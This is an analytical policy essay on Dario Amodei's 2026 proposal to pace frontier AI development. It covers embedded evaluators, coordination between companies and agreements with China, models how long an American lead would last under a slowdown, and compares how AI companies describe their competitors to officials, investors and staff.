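The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each company would give outsiders, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require the same of other developers. Amodei considers it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company is more likely to slow down if it trusts that its competitors are doing the same.

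Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government's help, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes as an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" without waiting for legislation.

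Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei sets out four levels of agreement:

1. a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as AI-assisted work on biological weapons
2. testing of models for acute risks, with a global standards body
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
4. a broad limit on AI development, up to a full pause.

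Amodei thinks any agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough that a country couldn't gain a decisive military advantage by cheating (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He considers a broad limit much harder to achieve than the others, because each side would have a strong incentive to break it.

Until there is an agreement, China limits how far the other two steps can go. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) quotes his reasons in *The Race to What?*. Those projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risk of building AI that doesn't do what its developers intend. Even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies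 militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The phrase about American companies "carefully preventing" the risks fits badly with the rest of the essay. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was that an American company had failed to prevent them, and he said other AI companies should act as though they had failed too. The military argument avoids this problem because it would apply even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones.

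### How much time a lead buys

Suppose American companies lead by L months, meaning Chinese developers at their present speed need L months to reach today's American level. The Americans slow to a fraction r of their former speed while the Chinese keep theirs. Each month, the Chinese make a month's progress and the Americans make r of a month's, so the gap shrinks by 1 − r months. The lead lasts L/(1 − r) months. At half speed, a 4-month lead lasts 8 months and a 12-month lead lasts 24. At three-quarters speed, the same leads last 16 and 48 months.

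If American companies slow down, the total delay to their progress before China catches up equals the lead they started with. A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the delay. With a 4-month lead, they could make 4 months' progress in 8 months at half speed, or 12 months' progress in 16 months at three-quarters speed. Either way, China catches up when they are 4 months behind their old schedule.

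This is a problem for Amodei, who hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The American lead would have to be that long to provide the time by itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a 12-month lead would provide only the minimum he hoped for.

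Amodei therefore needs either an agreement with China or a longer lead, and he asks for both. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote access to data centres, better security, and measures against distillation. Kumari reports that he expects these to widen the lead over the next three to five years. Asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead are compatible if the controls also slow Chinese developers, though The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension between the two requests. If the controls halved Chinese developers' speed, American companies could also halve theirs without losing ground.

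Timing is a more serious difficulty. Measures that work over three to five years won't do much about a swarm that might be dangerous in 6 to 12 months, so American companies have only their current lead to deal with that danger. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers don't speed up. If they began to automate their own research and worked 50% faster, an American industry running at half speed would lose a 4-month lead in 4 months.

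The case for slowing down is stronger if Chinese developers depend on copying American ones. Suppose half of their progress comes from copying, and that half slows in proportion to American progress. If American developers slowed to half speed, Chinese developers would slow to three-quarters of their former speed, and the gap would close half as quickly as it would without copying.

| American lead at the start | How long it lasts at half speed, without copying | How long it lasts at half speed, if half of Chinese progress is copied |
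|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Even after catching up, the Chinese developers in this example wouldn't pull ahead. With nothing left to copy, they would have to rely on their own work, which progresses at half their former speed, the same speed as the Americans. If they depended entirely on copying, they could never pull ahead. American companies would risk falling behind only if they went slower than Chinese developers could go by themselves.

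So the more of China's progress Anthropic attributes to copying, the more it should think American companies can safely slow down. It attributes much of that progress to copying, though The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* notes that it also blames smuggled chips and foreign data centres. Four days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government may have known about this, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

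None of this shows that copying accounts for as much as half of China's progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have published genuine innovations. But Chinese developers can also learn from American research papers and products without distilling anything, and a slowdown would also leave them fewer of those to learn from. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow down unilaterally, given that it is the only country able to produce a frontier model. The post observes that the need for a global agreement depends on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United States.

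The same formula applies to competition between companies, where the leads are shorter. In November Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a 3-month lead over its nearest American competitor slowed to half speed alone, it would lose that lead in 6 months. A Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind would need 12 to 24 months to catch up. A company acting alone would therefore be caught by an American competitor first, and China becomes the limit only once the American companies have agreed to slow down together.

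Amodei's plan reflects this, which is the main reason not to call the essay displacement. Companies would coordinate to address the pressure they put on each other, and the lead over China would determine how far they could then slow down. Anthropic's *2028*, published four months earlier, covered only the competition with China.

At the end of November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" given how close the competitors were. Six weeks is about half of a 3-month lead over another American company, but at most a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Either lead would probably shrink by less than the full delay, because staff can do other work while they wait.

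### Who agreed, and to how much

Altman replied the day the essay came out. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

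These replies committed nobody to building AI more slowly. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. Altman agreed with the goal but promised only the evaluators. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before they release a model. Still, three competitors publicly agreed with a fourth that they should all slow down, which would be hard to explain if China were the only competitor they worried about.

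President Trump rejected the idea within days. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. According to Reuters, as cited by Kumari, he said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed with him.

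Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but Amodei wants to use part of the lead to make AI safer, while Trump wants to keep all of it. Amodei proposed a slowdown short enough to leave the United States in front. He still has to explain how officials would know when to end it, because if they overestimated the lead, China could move ahead before they realized their mistake.

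For years, companies had told officials that the important race was with China. When several of their leaders wanted to slow down, the president gave that race as his reason to refuse. He may not have gotten the argument from the companies, since his administration was calling for American dominance in AI before they sent in their 2025 submissions. But the companies had done a lot to make it familiar.

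Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the same argument four days before the essay. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said at an event in Washington. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Amodei cited Bessent approvingly on the danger of a Chinese lead, perhaps hoping to show the administration that someone could share its fear of China and still want to slow down. Bessent wasn't persuaded. According to Yeni Safak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*, he later warned a House committee against letting the large labs have "regulatory capture" and said that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this".

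The Chinese state press also criticized the proposal. Alberto quotes the Global Times as calling it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The part about barriers is accurate, since Amodei says he wants to restrict China's supply of chips. The newspaper left out that he also wants to restrain American companies, and that one of his proposed steps is an agreement with China.

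### What the lead is for, and whether China would cooperate

Bauschard, who teaches debate and writes about education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never explains what a lead in AI consists of. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and neither fact shows who would win a war. Drones, for example, require minerals, factories and trained soldiers as well as AI. He would rather ask whether one side has a specific capability that the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack it can't detect or recover from.

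This affects the arithmetic because L isn't a single number. The United States might be a year ahead in one military use of AI and behind in another, and slowing the development of general models would affect these uses differently. Amodei could reply that general models will soon drive progress in all of them. That would justify using a single number, but it is a forecast, and many disagreements about AI and national power are really about whether that forecast is correct.

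Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey its government. This seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that, if they didn't, they could use it to dominate others.

His worry about provocation is harder to answer. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, he writes that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Amodei's plan needs a lead long enough to give American companies time to be careful, but not so long or threatening that China tries to end it by such means.

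The New Indian Express raises a related problem, using a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two sides decide whether to race or pause, depending on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. There are four outcomes:

- both sides pause
- both sides race
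- both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage
- the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up.

The newspaper argues that Amodei is preparing for the last of these. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. On this view, Amodei emphasized the wrong measure, writing three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Chip controls could still provide more time, because a follower with fewer chips sprints more slowly, but they may also give it a reason to distrust the country asking it to stop.

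Hostile language could make this worse. In the model, the more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for agreement, and Trump and Bessent were telling China that the winner would gain everything. Amodei's warning about military domination has a similar effect, even though he wants an agreement. But two governments can dislike each other and still cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

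Those treaties covered things each side could check. The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. The SALT agreements, which Amodei offers as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement, capped missiles that satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The evaluators might help if China also admitted them, but giving foreign inspectors an employee's access would be a lot to ask of either government.

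### Who should set the pace

Other critics were less concerned with China than with who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) praised Amodei for naming the race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. He doubted that the industry could police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors stationed at some banks, but Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

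Amodei partly answered this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to independent tests and audits, and admit evaluators. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and the government could block unsafe models. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also opposed using such a law to override stronger state rules, one of OpenAI and Google's main requests in 2025.

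The law would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. A developer that trained two such models a year and waited 90 days after each would go without the new models' help for at most six months of the year. Even if it made no progress during those months, it would still advance at least half as fast as it would without the wait. At half speed, as in the example above, a lead of 6 to 12 months lasts one to two years. The actual slowdown should be much smaller, because the developer's staff could keep working with the older models.

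Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, had the opposite worry to Karpf's. He argued that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would control AI, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules, as Freedom Bunker reports. Representative Greg Casar thought the plan was too weak and called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, both of which would apply even if China had no AI industry. Because he gives all three reasons together, it isn't clear how much his position depends on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every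 relevant country joined. His answer would show whether China is what stands in the way or whether his real reasons are the other two.

The same post says the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. If so, commercial rivalry is already weakening the step that labs were supposed to be able to take without anyone else's agreement.

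### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had begun to discuss AI safety before Amodei wrote his proposal. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that at the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments planned a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent credited the American lead in AI for the talks. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage. This is the best argument for combining chip controls with diplomacy, but it assumes that China will respond to being behind by bargaining rather than by trying harder to catch up.

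After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced further cooperation and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Less than three weeks earlier, Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. Hostile language evidently hadn't prevented a modest agreement, though it might still prevent a more demanding one. In October, International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but thought more cooperation with China was desirable.

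In a speech in New York in November, Bessent said the two governments had set up a dialogue on what he called "super intelligence" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). They would share practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. He warned that "our interests will not always coincide", and neither side committed to slowing down.

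On Amodei's scale, this falls short of the second level, since exchanging advice about tests is easier than agreeing to run them. If an American or Chinese model caused serious damage, a hotline might still keep the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But none of this slows Chinese developers, so it gives American companies no more time than their lead already does.

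## What the companies say about competing with one another

In September 2026 Amodei blamed commercial competition for making AI more dangerous, but that was one essay from an unusually alarming month. The companies also describe their competitors in emails, staff memos, safety policies and share prospectuses, where they have less reason to use an administration's preferred terms. If China is as prominent in those documents as in the submissions to government, the charge of displacement is weak.

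### DeepMind in OpenAI's founding emails

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. Both sides have since published some of the founders' emails. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". According to the New Yorker, Altman told intelligence officials two years later that China had such a project.

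Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab run by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers, and said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but objected that Musk's own plan for controlling OpenAI could lead to the same thing. By December 2018 Musk thought that without a dramatic change OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google, and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

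In July 2017, just after China's State Council published its AI plan, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about the plan and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. He was worried that China would steal OpenAI's work, but he thought DeepMind was the competitor that might win.

The founders weren't trying to impress officials in these messages, so the messages are good evidence that fear of Google was a real motive for starting OpenAI. The evidence is limited, though, because each side in a lawsuit publishes the emails that help it, and these end in 2018, years before a Chinese lab had a model that could compete with OpenAI's products.

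### A post about DeepSeek and a memo about Google

On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, Altman called it "an impressive model" in a post on X. He said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response.

It is unclear how much the schedule changed. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would be ready in about two weeks. OpenAI released a research tool called deep research on 2 February. It hadn't announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool came out early.

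Six weeks after Altman's post, Lehane called the same competitor "state-controlled" in his letter to the White House. Both descriptions could be sincere, since a company can make a good product and also answer to its government. But Lehane was warning officials about a hostile state, whereas Altman had told his followers about a business with a clever model.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information, Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He said OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on Pulse, a feature that prepares a daily briefing. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the release up from later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told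 reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its date. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and Gemini was winning users from ChatGPT. In both cases OpenAI responded as any company might when customers start trying another product, and national rivalry isn't needed to explain it. Gemini, the American competitor, seems to have caused more upheaval, since Altman rearranged the company's work and put off a new source of revenue. But the evidence for that response comes from a leaked memo, which is more revealing than the cheerful post about DeepSeek, and OpenAI's staff may also have received an anxious memo in January. Two cases can't settle whether Chinese or American companies cause more of the haste, but they suggest that both cause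 some of it.

A company can also hurry without taking less care if it finishes its tests, but there is some evidence that OpenAI shortened its own. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models for dangers, rather than the months they once had. Anonymous sources blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Four days later it announced new safety rules and said it had built automated evaluations that could keep up with a "faster cadence" of improvements.

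### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Those rules were the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tests for and the safeguards it requires. One clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

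Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and Max Tegmark told the magazine that the race to the bottom was speeding up. A respectable argument for the clause is that OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help a would-be terrorist who can already get the same help from another model. That argument holds only if the other model is about as useful to the terrorist. If OpenAI's is better, relaxing its safeguards adds danger.

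If OpenAI and one competitor both followed this rule, each could lower its safeguards only to a level above the other's. The company with the weaker safeguards couldn't use the rule, so the two couldn't take turns lowering their safeguards. If a third developer had no such rule, though, both could drop to just above its level. The two could also take turns lowering their safeguards if each overrated its own, which is easy to do when nobody can measure safeguards on a single scale.

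OpenAI didn't limit the clause to any country. A Chinese open-weight model might well trigger it, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, but an American company's careless release would also trigger it. In June 2026 OpenAI still said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic went further ten months after OpenAI. Its earlier safety policies had committed it to certain safeguards whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made some of the company's strongest commitments depend on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July, keeps those conditional commitments. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest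 protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet.

An appendix sets out three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
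- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their safety measures, and delay if it has to.
- One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The threshold for "highly capable" is met only if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

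Anthropic makes no firm commitment in the appendix for a fourth situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this may be the usual situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, a point it clarified in April, but that is a statement of intent. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is, much as OpenAI's 2018 charter left OpenAI to judge which other projects were safe enough to help. OpenAI promised more in its charter, because it said it would stop competing with a careful project, while Anthropic promises only to be as careful as the others.

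*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold might have required Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new version, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

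Any company could use others' carelessness as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is doing so. The question of displacement depends on whose progress the company treats as a limit on its caution, and in the appendix that is any competitor's, American or Chinese. Anthropic's *2028*, published three months later, blamed only Chinese labs for the pressure to skip safety measures. But Anthropic had already made the argument more generally in its safety policy, so the narrower version can't be the only one it believes.

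### What investors read

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Saini and Wang (2026) report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI filed for a listing confidentially in June. Because that filing is confidential, investors can't yet make the same comparison for OpenAI.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026) shows the commercial pressure on Anthropic. The company told investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". It also admitted that its safety work could "slow our capability gains" compared with developers that accept fewer limits. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing for six months, many customers would keep using the older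 models, but they would have a reason to leave as soon as a competitor released something better.

Anthropic also can't cut its main cost during a delay. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at the early 2026 rate, and it owes that money however its business does. A long delay would therefore be expensive for Anthropic even if no Chinese lab existed.

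Google competes with Anthropic but is also its shareholder and supplier. It owns about 13.7% of Anthropic, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* (2026), and CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud services. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a sale but gets some of the money back through these two roles.

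Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi and had been broadly sympathetic to pacing, read the whole filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as a main reason for slowing down. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want everyone to stop doing something and still refuse to stop alone. But an investor reading the filing would get a much stronger sense than a reader of *2028* that other developers are the reason Anthropic can't wait.

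The prospectus also discusses China, but mostly not as a competitor. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists seven kinds of disclosure about China, including limits on whom Anthropic may serve, rules on sending data abroad, the risk of a conflict over Taiwan that would cut off chips, and hacking. Many of these concern what the American government might do because of China. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two Anthropic models, and the company suspended all customers' access to them until the department lifted the restrictions.

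Chinese developers appear more like business competitors in two of the disclosures Zhou describes. One is about distillation, which could let others launch similar products more cheaply. In the other, Anthropic warns that stricter regulation in the West could help competitors in less regulated regions. Leading the Future, the network whose opponents Anthropic helps to fund, makes a similar argument. Anthropic's warning is not necessarily hypocritical, since a company can support a law and still have to tell investors what it might cost, but it shows that Anthropic thinks the argument has some force.

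Chinese labs also compete on price. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. These figures cover one platform, and some open models are American, but they suggest that Chinese developers already compete commercially for cheaper work.

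SpaceX, which merged with Musk's xAI and went public in June, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as its main AI competitors in a filing, according to International Business Times Australia.

Prospectuses have their own bias. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of, and listing a risk doesn't show that executives worry about it. But the threat of lawsuits also discourages companies from leaving out competitors, and they don't face that threat when they write to the White House.

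### The texts side by side

The table applies the five questions to these documents and to the main texts from earlier sections. It lists texts written for colleagues, customers and investors first, then safety policies, public essays and campaigns, and finally appeals to government.

| Text and audience | Named rival | Reason to hurry | Main request | Who would bear the cost | Commercial rivals |
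|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI founders' emails, 2015–18 | DeepMind, and once China | DeepMind's progress | Money and researchers | Donors | Named and feared |
| Altman's memo to staff, December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 | Work on ChatGPT first | OpenAI's other products | Named |
| Altman's post on R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek | A good, cheap product | None | Nobody | Praised |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Other AI developers | Shrinking differences between models | Capital | Investors | A main business risk |
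| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Other AGI projects | Competition between projects | Cooperation close to AGI | OpenAI | Offered help |
| OpenAI's safety framework, 2025 | Any frontier developer | None given | Freedom to relax safeguards | The public, if OpenAI misjudges the risk | Unnamed |
| Anthropic's safety policy, 2026 | Any frontier developer | Careless developers setting the pace | Safety standards for the industry | All frontier developers | Unnamed |
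| Amodei on DeepSeek, January 2025 | China | Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 | Chip controls | Chip sellers, Chinese developers | Set aside |
| Amodei's January 2026 essay | China and AI companies | Both contests | Chip controls, legislation | Chip sellers, developers | A source of danger |
| Anthropic's *2028*, May 2026 | China | Chinese labs close behind | Chip controls, action on copying | Chip sellers, Chinese developers | Partners against copying |
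| Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay | China and other labs | Leads of about two months | Faster building, no delays to releases | The public, if a release is unsafe | Criticised |
| Amodei's September 2026 essay | AI companies and China | Commercial incentives, self-improving AI | A joint slowdown, chip controls | All frontier developers, chip sellers | Invited to cooperate |
| Leading the Future, to voters | China | State laws that slow developers | Light federal rules | People whom state laws protect | Absent |
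| Altman to intelligence officials, 2017 (alleged) | China | A Chinese AGI project | Billions in funding | Taxpayers | Not reported |
| Zuckerberg to the Senate, 2018 | Chinese companies | Fear of falling behind | Room to innovate | Users who want stricter rules | Absent from this argument |
| Clark to the House, 2018 | None, apart from the attached charter | Competition between projects, in the charter | Research funding, shared norms | Taxpayers | Only in the charter |
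| OpenAI to the White House, 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party | China's 2030 target | Relief from state laws, fair use, finance | States, copyright holders, taxpayers | Hinted at |
| Google to the White House, 2025 | No country | Rising demand, an uncertain lead | Relief from state laws, fair use | States, copyright holders | Hinted at |
| Anthropic to the White House, 2025 | China and "adversaries" | Powerful AI within two years | Chip controls, federal testing | Chip sellers | Unnamed |
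| Chhabra to the Senate, 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party | A gap that China could close | Chip controls | Chip sellers | Asked to give up Chinese-owned customers |
| Huang to President Trump, 2025 | China, mainly Huawei | Loss of the Chinese market | Permission to sell chips | American security, if Amodei is right | Huawei |

The named rival changes with the audience. Six of the eight appeals to government name China or Chinese companies, and none names an American AI developer as the rival. In the first seven rows, the rival is always another developer, and China as a country appears only in Musk's email. All five public essays name China, and three also blame or criticise other AI companies.

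These are well-known texts, not a random sample, and critics drew attention to several of them because they mention China. They also cover different subjects, and a memo about ChatGPT would not be expected to discuss export law. It therefore helps to compare one company's writing within a short period. In 2025 OpenAI's leaders described DeepSeek to users as a welcome competitor, told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was the rival, and told staff to respond to Google. In 2026 Anthropic wrote about competition among developers in its safety policy, its prospectus and two of Amodei's public essays, but left it out of *2028*. OpenAI's pattern looks more like rivalry with China displacing domestic competition, because its account for officials is the one that omits American competitors.

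### Other reasons for the silence

Antitrust law is one possible reason a company's lawyers might cut a proposal for a joint slowdown from a policy submission. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and if three developers agreed to release models more slowly, their customers could accuse them of conspiring to limit supply. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that invites competitors to collude, even if they don't respond.

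The same lawyer would have little reason to cut a sentence admitting that competitors make the company hurry. Companies routinely make this admission in prospectuses, and it is useful to those accused of monopoly. When Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser, he gave weight to the new competition from AI chatbots. So antitrust law explains why companies didn't propose coordination much better than it explains why they didn't describe the rivalry.

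Another explanation is that authors write about what governments can change. The US government can restrict chip exports, but it can't order a chief executive to be less ambitious. This explanation fits Chhabra's testimony on chips well, but it fits texts about safety rules less well, because Congress can impose those rules on every American developer at once. When Altman told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, competition among American companies was directly relevant, since the requirement would have held back his competitors too.

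The simplest explanation for why companies write to the government about China rather than one another is that they believe China matters more. An executive may think losing customers to Google would be annoying but losing to China would be a catastrophe, and write about the catastrophe. Anthropic has given up sales to Chinese-owned companies, which is some evidence of sincerity. But an executive can sincerely believe that China is the greater danger and still be hurrying because of Google. An official deciding whether to slow American companies down needs to know both whether executives see China as the greater danger and whether they are hurrying because of American rivals.

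Better evidence could separate these explanations. If antitrust law is the reason, companies should start describing their rivalry to officials once a waiver protects them. If they write only about what governments can change, they should mention the rivalry whenever they discuss domestic safety rules, as Amodei does in his September essay. If they believe China matters more, their internal documents about release dates should often mention Chinese labs, even in months when no Chinese model is in the news. If the explanation is displacement, those documents should be mostly about American competitors while the same executives tell officials about China.

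The lawsuits have produced such documents for OpenAI's first years but few for 2024 onwards, when the China argument became common. Congress could get some of the evidence sooner by asking executives under oath which competitor's release last made them change a launch date, and what testing they dropped to meet the new date.

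## Whether China is racing for the same goal

An executive who hurries because of competition from Google could still be right about China. Warnings about a Chinese victory tend to conflate whether China is trying to build AGI, whether its developers are close to the American ones, and whether it would matter if China took the lead without racing for it. Sceptics have good evidence about China's aims, but most of the companies' warnings depend more on the other two questions.

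### What Chinese planners ask for

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party takes an instrumental view of AI, asking what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies a country benefits from by using them widely.

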